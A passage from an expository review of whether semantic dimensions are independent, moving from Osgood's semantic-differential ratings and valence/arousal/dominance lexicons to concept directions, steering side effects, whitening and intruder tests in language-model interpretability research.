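| Kitten | 2 | −2 |
| Feather | 1 | −1 |
| Earthquake | −2 | 2 |
| Wasp | −1 | 1 |
| Coward | −2 | −2 |
| Rag | −1 | −1 |

Over all eight concepts, the products of the two ratings add up to 0, so the correlation is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. If we leave out "kitten" and "earthquake", the products add up to 8 and the squares in each column add up to 12, so the correlation is 8/12 = 0.67 and the angle is 48 degrees. If we leave out "hero" and "coward" instead, the correlation is −0.67 and the angle is 132 degrees, even though each concept's ratings stay the same.

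A list of political terms might be one-sided in this way, with popular leaders and failed policies but hardly anything that people like for being small and gentle. Tyrants are strong but bad, though, so a list with many of them would have a weaker correlation between strength and goodness.

The topic can also change what a scale means. A "strong" government may be one that works well, which is close to "good", while a "strong" smell is often unpleasant. Researchers call this concept-scale interaction. Unlike the effect in the table, it changes the ratings themselves, so adding more varied concepts to the list wouldn't remove it from the political concepts.

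*Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data* (Mayerberg and Bean, 1978) shows how much the grouping of scales can change when the concepts come from a narrow topic. In the first dataset, 311 graduate students rated six mathematical concepts, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that were all supposed to measure evaluation. But "simple" and "easy" formed one factor, "lucid", "clear" and "intelligible" another, and "valuable", "meaningful", "important" and "useful" a third, while "good" had a factor to itself. In the second dataset, 584 first-year students rated concepts about themselves and studying. The 15 scales, five for each of Osgood's factors, split into small clusters instead of forming evaluation, potency and activity.

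These results don't bear directly on the political case, because Mayerberg and Bean correlated ratings across people. Their factors depend on whether the students who find algebra easier also find it more useful. The political correlation is across concepts, and two scales can be correlated across concepts without being correlated across people.

The correlation may also depend on who does the rating. In *A Factor Analytic Study of Semantic Structures*, Wozniak (1963) had 241 first-year students rate 19 concepts on 40 scales, and divided them into three groups by how open or closed their belief systems were. Potency and activity merged into a single factor, dynamism, in the most open and most closed groups but stayed separate in the middle group. All the students rated the same concepts on the same scales, so the choice of concepts can't explain the difference.

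However, chance might explain this. The groups averaged only about 80 students each, and the open and closed groups resembled each other, though Wozniak had expected them to differ. The analysis also extracted six factors for the closed group, five for the open group and four for the middle group, which can affect whether two dimensions merge.

### Factors that have to be perpendicular

After extracting factors, researchers usually rotate them to make them easier to interpret. The most common method, varimax, keeps the factors at right angles. Wozniak used it, as did Osgood in the 1968 report. Mayerberg and Bean chose oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, because they expected similar concepts to produce correlated factors.

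Suppose a study has equally many potency and activity scales, and the two groups form tight clusters 60 degrees apart. Oblique rotation can put a factor through the middle of each cluster and report a correlation of 0.5 between them. Varimax can't, because its two factors must be 90 degrees apart. It places each one 15 degrees outside its cluster, so a potency scale has a loading of cos 15° = 0.97 on the potency factor and cos 75° = 0.26 on the activity factor. For activity scales, the loadings are the other way round. The correlation between a potency scale and an activity scale is still

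0.97 × 0.26 + 0.26 × 0.97 = 0.50

but it now shows up only in the small loadings, which are easy to overlook in a table with dozens of scales. If the clusters are only 26 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, the loadings become 0.85 and 0.53. A researcher might then decide that one factor is enough for both clusters and call it dynamism.

Varimax keeps factors at right angles, so getting separate factors for evaluation, potency and activity doesn't show that people's judgements of goodness, strength and activity are uncorrelated. The same is true of principal components. To test for correlation, researchers have to use oblique rotation or measure each dimension separately and correlate the scores.

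### Valence, arousal and dominance

In 1974, Albert Mehrabian and James Russell recast evaluation, activity and potency as emotional responses, now usually called valence, arousal and dominance. Later researchers often skipped the factor analysis and asked people to rate words on each dimension separately, so nothing in the method keeps the scores uncorrelated.

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert published such ratings for 13,915 English words in 2013, and Hollis and Westbury used them to label word2vec's components. The correlation between valence and dominance is about 0.72, according to Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Ousiometrics*, which puts the two dimensions 44 degrees apart. Dodds and colleagues analysed a larger set, the NRC VAD lexicon, which the computational linguist Saif Mohammad published in 2018. Mohammad showed people four terms at a time and asked which was highest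 and which lowest on one dimension. For 20,006 terms, the correlations are:

| Pair | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and dominance | 0.49 | 61° |
| Arousal and dominance | 0.30 | 73° |
| Valence and arousal | −0.27 | 106° |

With this many terms, chance correlations would typically be about 0.007. Arousal and dominance, the counterparts of activity and potency, are correlated, but much too weakly to form a single dynamism dimension. Valence and arousal are negatively correlated, whereas political concepts rated as good tended to be rated as active. The two results come from different scales and decades, but they fit the idea that the correlations depend on which concepts people rate.

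Mohammad called valence and dominance "slightly correlated" and suspected that raters in the 2013 study hadn't fully understood the difference between them. The evidence was that the dominance ratings had a reliability of only 0.77. But low reliability alone would make a correlation look weaker. With reliabilities of 0.91 for valence and 0.77 for dominance, the standard correction for random error raises the correlation from 0.72 to 0.72/√(0.91 × 0.77) = 0.86. Mohammad's explanation therefore requires a systematic error, such as raters answering the dominance question as if it were about valence.

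Dodds and colleagues think the correlations are real and attribute them to the attempt to impose three dimensions by describing their end points. Mohammad's instructions described high dominance with terms such as "powerful", "important" and "autonomous", and low dominance with "weak" and "submissive" but also "cared-for". Most of these terms are not neutral in valence. An older study described low valence partly as being "bored", which also suggests low arousal. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the meanings of the words, but the ratings alone can't show how much.

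### Power, danger and structure

Dodds and colleagues proposed replacing the three dimensions. They centred the scores in Mohammad's lexicon and applied singular value decomposition, which on centred data finds the same axes as PCA. They named the resulting axes goodness, aggression and structure, after the words at the ends. Then they rotated the first two by 45 degrees to get power and danger. Each new score is a weighted sum of the old ones:

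| New axis | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 0.86 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 55.6% |
| Aggression | −0.16 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Structure | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.69 | 9.1% |
| Power | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 45.5% |
| Danger | −0.72 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 45.5% |

"Success" is very high on power and near zero on danger, and "murderer" is the reverse. High scores on structure mean a lack of it, so "confetti" and "popcorn" score high and "protocol" and "corporation" score low. Power combines valence, arousal and dominance with positive weights, so it resembles the pattern in Osgood's political ratings, where good, strong and active went together.

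The method makes words' scores on goodness and aggression uncorrelated, but rotating these axes by 45 degrees to get power and danger makes the scores correlated, even though the new axes are still perpendicular. The covariance of power and danger is half the difference between the variances of the original two dimensions, (35.3 − 55.6)/2 = −10.15. Dividing by the variance of each new dimension, 45.45, gives a correlation of −0.22, the value that Dodds and colleagues report. This is smaller than the correlations among valence, arousal and dominance, but far too large to be due to chance. If lack of correlation were the only test, goodness, aggression and structure would be the better axes.

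Dodds and colleagues prefer the power and danger axes mainly because of how people use words. They weighted words by frequency in seven bodies of text, including English fiction, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter. In all seven, the words leaned toward the safe end of the danger axis, but their power scores showed no comparable bias. A single bias toward safety describes this pattern more simply than the two biases that appear on the other pair of axes, one toward goodness and one toward low aggression.

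However, this argument depends heavily on common words. "Be" has a danger score of −0.30 and alone accounts for the highest peak in the charts for Jane Austen's novels, the *New York Times* and Twitter. It's doubtful that people use "be" because it is a safe word.

Dodds and colleagues' study of fictional characters provides more independent support. They analysed ratings of 2,000 characters on 464 traits, and the first three dimensions resembled power, danger and structure without further rotation. The leading traits of these dimensions were lazy/diligent, nice/naughty and scheduled/spontaneous, respectively. The analysis began with hundreds of scales, as Osgood's method requires, but the match still depends on how one interprets the lists of traits.

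The word analysis had only three scores per word, for valence, arousal and dominance, so it could find better mixtures of these but not a dimension that Mohammad hadn't asked about. Dodds and colleagues themselves recommend that future studies start with 20 to 50 simple scales.

### From ratings to word vectors

Hollis and Westbury offered the "complex context" explanation only as a possibility and didn't test it. Some mixing was unavoidable anyway, because the ratings they used were already correlated and principal components can't be correlated with each other. Suppose the correlation of 0.72 between valence and dominance also holds for their 12,344 words. If one principal component matched the valence ratings perfectly, no other component could correlate with dominance above √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69. This limit doesn't depend on the text used to train the vectors.

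"Context" also means different things in the two cases. Osgood's contexts were the sets of concepts that people judged, whereas Hollis and Westbury's context was the training text, and the words they analysed came from a broad vocabulary. Word2vec also gives "strong" a single vector, which combines its uses in phrases like "strong government" and "strong coffee".

Correlated dimensions of this kind also could not explain much of the overlap between word2vec's coordinates. Correlations among valence, arousal and dominance can only redistribute variance among the three directions these properties span, while the overlap that Hollis and Westbury measured involves dozens of directions.

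To test the context explanation directly, researchers could train one set of vectors on political news and another on a different kind of text, such as fiction, with several runs of each to allow for chance differences. They could then score the same words for valence and dominance in both sets and compare the correlations. Changing the word list while keeping the vectors fixed would show how much the correlation depends on the choice of concepts. Researchers have found a similar structure in language models, which would allow a closer copy of Osgood's comparison because their vector for "strong" can differ between a sentence about a government and one about coffee.

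## Are concept directions in language models orthogonal?

Directions for unrelated concepts in a language model are usually close to perpendicular. The model's vectors have thousands of coordinates, which leaves plenty of room to keep concepts apart. But directions for the qualities on psychologists' rating scales often overlap, in much the same pattern as people's ratings of those qualities correlate. For example, people tend to rate kind things as soft, so a model that learns this association might represent kindness and softness by overlapping directions.

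### Why random directions are almost perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in a space with n coordinates averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. To find the standard deviation, we can turn the axes so that the first axis points along one of the directions. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a unit vector along the other. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n.

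| Coordinates | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range that contains 99.9% of cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| 3,840 | 0.016 | −0.053 to 0.053 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | −0.036 to 0.036 |

*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) confirms the last row of the table by sampling random pairs of vectors in a space with about as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 70B's.

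A space with n coordinates can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Choosing directions at random can produce about exp(nε²/4) of them whose pairwise cosines all lie between −ε and ε. For n = 8,192 and ε = 0.1, that is nearly 800 million directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use constructions of this kind in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to prove that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

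Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has coordinates. The cost is interference. If feature j has strength fⱼ and a direction wⱼ of length 1, the network's vector is h = Σ fⱼwⱼ, and reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. If 20 others are active at strength 1 and all the directions are random, the error is typically √(20/8,192), or 0.05. With 300 coordinates it would be 0.26. Interference stays small as long as few features are active at once.

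A nonlinear readout can recover features even when they overlap extremely. Shi and colleagues discuss two nonnegative features, f₁ and f₂, that a network stores in a single coordinate as h = f₁ − f₂. If the features are rarely active together, the positive part of h gives f₁ and the negative part gives f₂, with almost no error. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

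Superposition explains how a model could keep a huge number of concepts nearly separate, but not which concepts should overlap. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* criticises the usual account for treating any nearly perpendicular arrangement as equally good, when the position of each feature may carry meaning. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that overlapping representations make a network generalise automatically. If the directions for "kind" and "soft" overlap, whatever the network learns about kind things partly applies to soft ones.

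A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts, because unrelated directions would give the same result. If directions spread evenly across n coordinates, the standard deviation of their cosines is about 1/√n, so a cosine of 0.2 in 3,840 coordinates is about 12 standard deviations from 0. If they spread unevenly and have a mean of zero, the standard deviation is about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of their covariance matrix. With a participation ratio of 100, the same cosine is only about 2 standard deviations from 0, however many coordinates there are. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) finds that feature directions from sparse autoencoders spread unevenly, especially in a model's middle layers. Cosines between directions built from random word pairs would therefore be a fairer baseline than 1/√n.

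### Twenty-eight directions from antonyms

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether overlaps between directions match human judgements. They used a survey by Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales between opposites, such as "kind/cruel" and "foolish/wise". Each person rated only some combinations of word and scale, so each word had about 24 ratings per scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens, leaving 301. They also dropped 12 of the 40 scales, leaving 28, because the 12 were near-duplicates, had too much variance or had too few antonyms.

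They built a direction for each scale from ten antonym pairs, as in the earlier kindness example. The vectors came from the fixed token tables of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the correlations between words' scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across scales.

Twenty-eight scales make 378 pairs. For each pair, Kozlowski and colleagues computed how strongly the two scales correlate in the survey and compared this with three measures from Gemma-3-12B:

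| Measure of overlap in the model | Correlation with the survey's pattern |
|---|---|
| Correlation of scores, 301 survey words | 0.82 |
| Correlation of scores, all tokens | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0.76 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the directions aren't perpendicular, because the cosines don't depend on which words people rated. The correlations in the first two rows could come partly from the choice of words, as with Osgood's political concepts. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar but somewhat weaker.

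These figures measure how closely the pattern of overlaps in the model matches the pattern in the survey, regardless of the overlaps' size. The correlation could be perfect even if every overlap in the model were a third as large as in the survey. The overlaps in Gemma were in fact smaller. Many cosines were below 0.05, which is within the range of chance, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, which corresponds to angles of 84 to 73 degrees. The directions are thus closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but they depart from right angles systematically.

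Directions with modest cosines can still produce highly correlated scores. Suppose beauty and kindness each combine a shared quality, goodness, with something of their own:

beauty = √0.2 × goodness + √0.8 × looks

kindness = √0.2 × goodness + √0.8 × care

If the directions for goodness, looks and care are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between beauty and kindness is 0.2. Suppose words' positions along the three directions are uncorrelated, with a variance of 9 for goodness and 1 for each of the others. The covariance of words' beauty and kindness scores is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and each score has a variance of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so their correlation is 1.8/2.6 = 0.69. Goodness is a small part of both directions, but it accounts for most of the variance in the scores because words differ so much along it.

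### Three components, but not quite Osgood's

In a PCA of the words' scores on the 28 scales, the first three components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance. If the scales were uncorrelated, the top three would explain about 11 percent in a very large sample, or about 17 percent by chance with only 301 words. The observed share is much higher, so the scales overlap, but they don't reduce to three dimensions because roughly half the variance lies outside those components.

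In both the survey and Gemma, the first component was evaluation, and the scale most closely tied to it was "bad/good". The survey's other two components were harder to match to potency and activity. The second had its highest loadings on "passive/active" and "slow/fast", which suggests activity, but its most extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which suggests potency. The third ran from "plain", "chair" and "box" to "tornado", "child" and "puppies", and Kozlowski and colleagues interpreted it as activity.

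Gemma's second component matched potency less well. Its strongest scales were "blank/colorful" and "bland/savory", and its words ran from "plain", "slow" and "base" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". Kozlowski and colleagues called it "vibrancy". The third component was close to activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. So the model's token table clearly reproduces Osgood's first dimension and roughly his third, but has no separate component for potency.

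The token table is only a model's starting point, so Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3. They put each of the 360 words into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the model's vectors over the tokens and the prompts. They built directions for 32 scales the same way. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8.

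They also applied PCA to the directions themselves, which removes the influence of the rated words. If the 32 directions were perpendicular and equally long, each component would hold 3.1 percent of the variance. But the first three together held more than 45 percent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and more than 33 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The first three components of the words' scores held over 70 percent, because the scores also reflect how widely words vary along the shared directions, as in the example of goodness.

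The first component again matched evaluation, but the second and third matched the survey's less well. Together, the three still spanned nearly the same space as the survey's components.

### Side effects of moving a word

Many methods for controlling a language model add a concept direction to its vectors, a technique called steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a theoretical ideal in which these directions are perpendicular, so changing one concept doesn't affect the others. If the directions aren't perpendicular, steering one concept should also change others.

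Moving a word vector a distance c along direction f changes its position along direction g by c times the cosine between f and g. With a cosine of 0.2, the vector moves a fifth as far along g as along f. It is unclear whether the model's judgements change accordingly, since its later layers could compensate for the shift or be unaffected by it.

Kozlowski and colleagues prompted each model with a question about whether a word such as "winter" is associated more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They averaged the results over ten antonym pairs per scale and both orders of the two options. Then they moved the word's vector by 35 percent of its length along another direction, such as the one from "ugly" to "beautiful", rescaled it to its original length and repeated the prompt.

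The side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, shifting one concept in the most closely aligned pairs changed answers about the other by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but followed the same pattern. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" could therefore also make the model rate it as kinder.

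In the follow-up study, Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the word's vector in a middle layer, but not the vector at the position where the model produces its answer. The side effects again varied with the cosines. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. The larger model was harder to steer in general, so its weaker side effects don't show that its concepts were more separate.

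Measuring an effect in percentage points can also hide it. Qwen3 1.7B seemed to show no side effects for many pairs of scales because its answers started with probabilities near 0 or 1, where even doubling the odds can change the probability by only a point or two. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the changes in log-odds instead, the cluster of apparent zeros disappeared.

These experiments show that the overlaps affect the model's behaviour, but the model may still have a cleaner direction for beauty. Most word pairs like "beautiful" and "ugly" also differ in how good they are, so averaging their differences mixes goodness into the direction. A method that removed goodness might find a direction with fewer side effects.

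### Whitening as a way to separate concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a different way to measure angles. A language model predicts the next token from the dot products between a context vector and the output vectors of all tokens. As with word2vec, training therefore gives no reason to prefer ordinary angles.

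"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" suggests choosing a geometry in which the directions for "causally separable" concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if we can vary each one freely while keeping the other fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. "English or French" and "English or Russian" are not causally separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

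To find such a geometry, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that the values of separable concepts are unrelated across a randomly chosen vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice to a family of geometries with one free number per coordinate. They set all these numbers to 1 for simplicity, which gives the product

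⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The same result comes from first multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then using the ordinary dot product. This transformation is called whitening. It makes all the coordinates uncorrelated and gives every direction a variance of 1.

In the earlier example, whitening divides goodness by 3, its standard deviation, and leaves looks and care unchanged. The cosine between beauty and kindness falls from 0.2 to 0.03. The correlation between words' scores on them also falls to 0.03, because in a whitened space the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between words' scores on them. *ConceptBasis* (2026) notes that a rotation couldn't have done this.

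Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. After whitening, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

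They also used the new geometry for steering. Adding the direction from male to female in the last layer made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King". When they added enough of this direction, "queen" became the most likely continuation of "Long live the". In this setting, the product above is proportional to the change in the log-odds of the other concept, so a value of 0 means no side effect on the next token.

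Other evidence on the need for whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from a model's output vectors were not meaningful without it. But *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are almost perpendicular even with the ordinary dot product.

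### Made-up concepts also look perpendicular

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to categories within categories. Making the next word more likely to be an animal shouldn't change how likely a mammal is relative to a bird. They proved that, if each category has a suitable vector, the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". They reported this pattern in Gemma-2B for hundreds of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

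Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening and high dimensions produce such results by themselves. They repeated the analysis with emotions and found that words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions. They got similar results with categories of random words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and with a table of random output vectors from an untrained model.

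A small case shows how this can happen. If a model had at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors perpendicular. Take six such vectors a to f, each of length 1, and put a, b and c in an invented category. Its vector is m = (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of m with a − m is

m · a − m · m = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

so the category is perpendicular to the difference between its member and itself, even though it means nothing. Gemma-2B has 2,048 coordinates and about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all its tokens exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately anyway.

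This criticism also applies to later work such as *When Language Representations Interact*, which treats near-zero products as a sign that concepts are separable. If random categories also give products near zero, the products for real concepts must be compared with them before they can support that conclusion.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, the post that first made the criticism. The plot of joy and sadness hadn't used a direction for joy. When the author estimated both directions, their cosine was 0.22, so they were neither perpendicular nor opposite. The author also argued that joy and sadness needn't be opposites in this geometry, because some contexts make words for both more likely.

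The revised paper also included stronger controls. The most informative one assigned the output vectors to words at random, which destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps their sizes and overlaps. Another paired each category with a random parent. The author described the following results:

| Vectors | Words used to estimate parent and child | Predicted right angle appears |
|---|---|---|
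| Original | Shared | Yes |
| Shuffled | Shared | Yes |
| Original | Separate | Yes |
| Shuffled | Separate | No |
| Original, random parent | Unrelated categories | No |

The second row confirms the critics' point, since sharing words is enough to produce the right angle. The third and fourth rows counter it by showing that only the original vectors keep the right angle when parent and child share no words.

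The last row addresses the tendency of random vectors in high dimensions to be nearly perpendicular, which would not produce the theorem's pattern. If a parent p and a child c have equal length and a cosine of ρ, the cosine between p and c − p is −√((1 − ρ)/2). For unrelated vectors, ρ is close to 0, so this cosine is about −0.71, far from the 0 of a right angle.

But the pattern may not extend to other kinds of concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested mathematical concepts in two models based on Qwen, using a similar method on the vectors of whole texts. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was −0.67 to −0.68, close to the −0.70 for unrelated concepts, whereas the theorem requires 0. These values imply a cosine of only about 0.1 between parents and children, so they were nearly perpendicular, like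 unrelated concepts, which contradicts the theorem's prediction.

The hierarchy could also have a simpler origin in how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar structure from these frequencies. In word2vec, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories, and the same pattern appears in language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but doesn't depend on concept directions being exactly perpendicular.

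### Does whitening remove meaning?

Kozlowski and colleagues object to whitening for a different reason. They accept that it reduces side effects, but argue that the overlaps it removes are part of what the words mean to people. When they whitened the vectors before building their 28 directions, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent.

In the beauty example, goodness accounts for 1.8/2.6, or 69 percent, of the variance in words' beauty scores before whitening and 3 percent afterwards. If people's ratings of beauty also depend heavily on whether they like something, the whitened scores should match those ratings less well.

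The drop in agreement with human ratings might also reflect added noise instead of lost associations. Whitening shrinks directions in which words vary a lot and enlarges those in which they hardly vary, which may be mostly noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The leading directions held 66 percent of the squared length of its embeddings before whitening and 12 percent afterwards. Researchers could test the noise explanation by whitening only the leading directions and leaving out the rest. If agreement still fell, noise from the weak directions couldn't be the reason.

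Park, Choe and Veitch can also reasonably reply that they didn't design their method to imitate human ratings. Someone who wants to change a word's gender without changing its language needs separate controls, whether or not people associate the two. Their assumption is also more plausible for the concepts they tested than for Kozlowski and colleagues' scales. Gender and language are roughly unrelated across a vocabulary, but kindness and softness probably aren't. When concepts are correlated, the argument for whitening doesn't guarantee perpendicular directions, even if we can imagine varying each concept separately.

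Both sides can therefore be right about their own use of the directions. According to Yao and colleagues, the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as equivalent. Someone who counts a stretched copy of a model as the same model can't also treat its ordinary angles as facts about meaning. But the match between ordinary cosines and human ratings is a fact about the trained model that needs explaining, even if another set of vectors would give the same predictions.

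### Separating the shared part from the rest

Researchers can also remove only what particular concepts have in common, without reshaping the whole space. In *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) suggest that "eggplant" is closer to "tomato" than to "ennui" only because both are vegetables. They test this by subtracting each vector's projection onto a set of other words and measuring the cosine between the remainders. In the example of beauty and kindness, removing the goodness they share leaves only looks and care, which are perpendicular.

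In CLIP's text embeddings, removing "purple" and "vegetable" from "eggplant" left a remainder that had a low average cosine with the remainders of other words. The method chooses which words to remove by minimizing this average, so a low value isn't surprising. The chosen words, such as "striped" and "animal" for "zebra", make sense, which is better evidence. Jiang and colleagues don't expect every pair of remainders to be perpendicular, because there are far more words than coordinates.

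To account for the shared part, *ConceptBasis* estimates the directions by fitting all the concept labels in one regression. This keeps the direction for one concept from absorbing the effect of others that tend to occur with it. The method also trains the directions towards being perpendicular, so right angles in its results are partly due to that training.

Concept directions that overlap heavily can still capture different information. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) used word ratings from Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert to fit directions for valence, arousal and dominance in GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Plisiecki then used about 58,000 Reddit comments to fit directions for 27 emotions, and measured their cosines with the first three directions. The emotions' cosines with valence and dominance correlated at 0.96, so dominance seemed to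 add almost nothing. But after Plisiecki removed the part of the dominance scores that valence could predict, anger, annoyance and disgust scored higher on dominance than fear and nervousness, as theories of emotion would suggest.

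## Can a coordinate be read from the words or sentences that score highest on it?

To find out what a coordinate stands for, researchers usually sort words or sentences by their value on it, take the ten or so highest, and look for something they share. If the top sentences for coordinate 80 were all about cooking, we might call it a cooking coordinate. This method needs no ratings, so it can suggest properties that nobody has thought to measure. It also works for any other direction, because we can sort embeddings by their dot product with it.

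Hollis and Westbury warned that a few extreme words may not be typical of the component they come from. A more basic problem is that the highest-scoring words or sentences often share a theme even when the direction is random.

### The word intruder test

When the same person names a theme and decides whether the words fit it, the result is hard to trust. The intruder test avoids this by giving the judge a question with a right answer. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) used it to evaluate topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*, and Mayhew (2013) lists the steps in slides of the same name. The tester takes the five most probable words of a topic, adds an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffles the six words. Someone then tries to find the intruder, which should be easy if the topic is coherent.

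Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran the test on word2vec vectors with 512 coordinates, trained mostly on news. There was one question for each end of each coordinate, or 1,024 in total. Each question had the four most extreme words at that end and one intruder from another coordinate, so a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. Three people found the intruder 31 percent of the time on average. If each end were either perfectly clear or pure guesswork, that score would mean about 14 percent of the ends were clear. Rotating the same vectors to independent components raised the score to 42 percent.

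All three people chose the correct intruder in 9 percent of the questions and the same wrong word in 12 percent. Guessing would produce about 1 percent and 3 percent, respectively. So people often saw a theme in the words that had nothing to do with how the coordinate ordered them.

Musil and Mareček also gave the test to GPT-3.5. The model tended to pick words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, moving the words round each time, and required at least three correct answers for a pass. GPT-3.5 passed 28 percent of the questions, which is close to the human score, but the chance level is different from that of the human test. A model that guessed independently each time would pass only 6 percent, and one that always chose the same position would pass none.

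Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to short passages of text. They studied 56 features from sparse autoencoders rather than raw coordinates. Each question had four passages that activated a feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one intruder that didn't activate it. The researchers served as the human judges and found the intruder 65 percent of the time overall, but 78 percent of the time in the highest tenth. A list of top items can therefore make a feature look clearer than it is over the rest of its range. Scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which supports using a language model as the judge.

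Passing the intruder test shows that a coordinate's top items resemble one another, but not that the coordinate represents what they have in common.

### One coordinate with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how misleading top items can be. They computed sentence embeddings for 624,712 sentences from four collections, using the final-layer vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each text. Each embedding has 768 coordinates. The top sentences for coordinate 221 depended on the collection:

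| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They describe an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

Someone with only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a coordinate for song meanings. The fourth collection was a broader sample of Wikipedia. Across all four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

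They then compared coordinates with two controls. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, which were the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was a random selection. Two people judged each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit a pattern |
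|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as coordinates did, and the patterns covered just as many of the ten sentences. The samples are small, though, and Shi and colleagues point out that the paper has no confidence intervals. The usual formula for proportions gives 95 percent intervals of about 61 to 91 percent for coordinates, 66 to 91 percent for random directions and 5 to 31 percent for random sentences. Coordinates and random directions therefore both clearly produce patterns more often than random sentences do, but the rate for coordinates could still be as much as 20 percentage points above or below the rate for random directions.

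The average of 2.5 patterns may come from fewer than the 25 annotated coordinates the paper refers to. The counts for the four collections are 5, 8, 6 and 6, which add up to 25, so 25 seems to be the number of sets. Comparing collections requires several sets for the same coordinate, so the number of different coordinates was probably much smaller.

### Why random directions look meaningful

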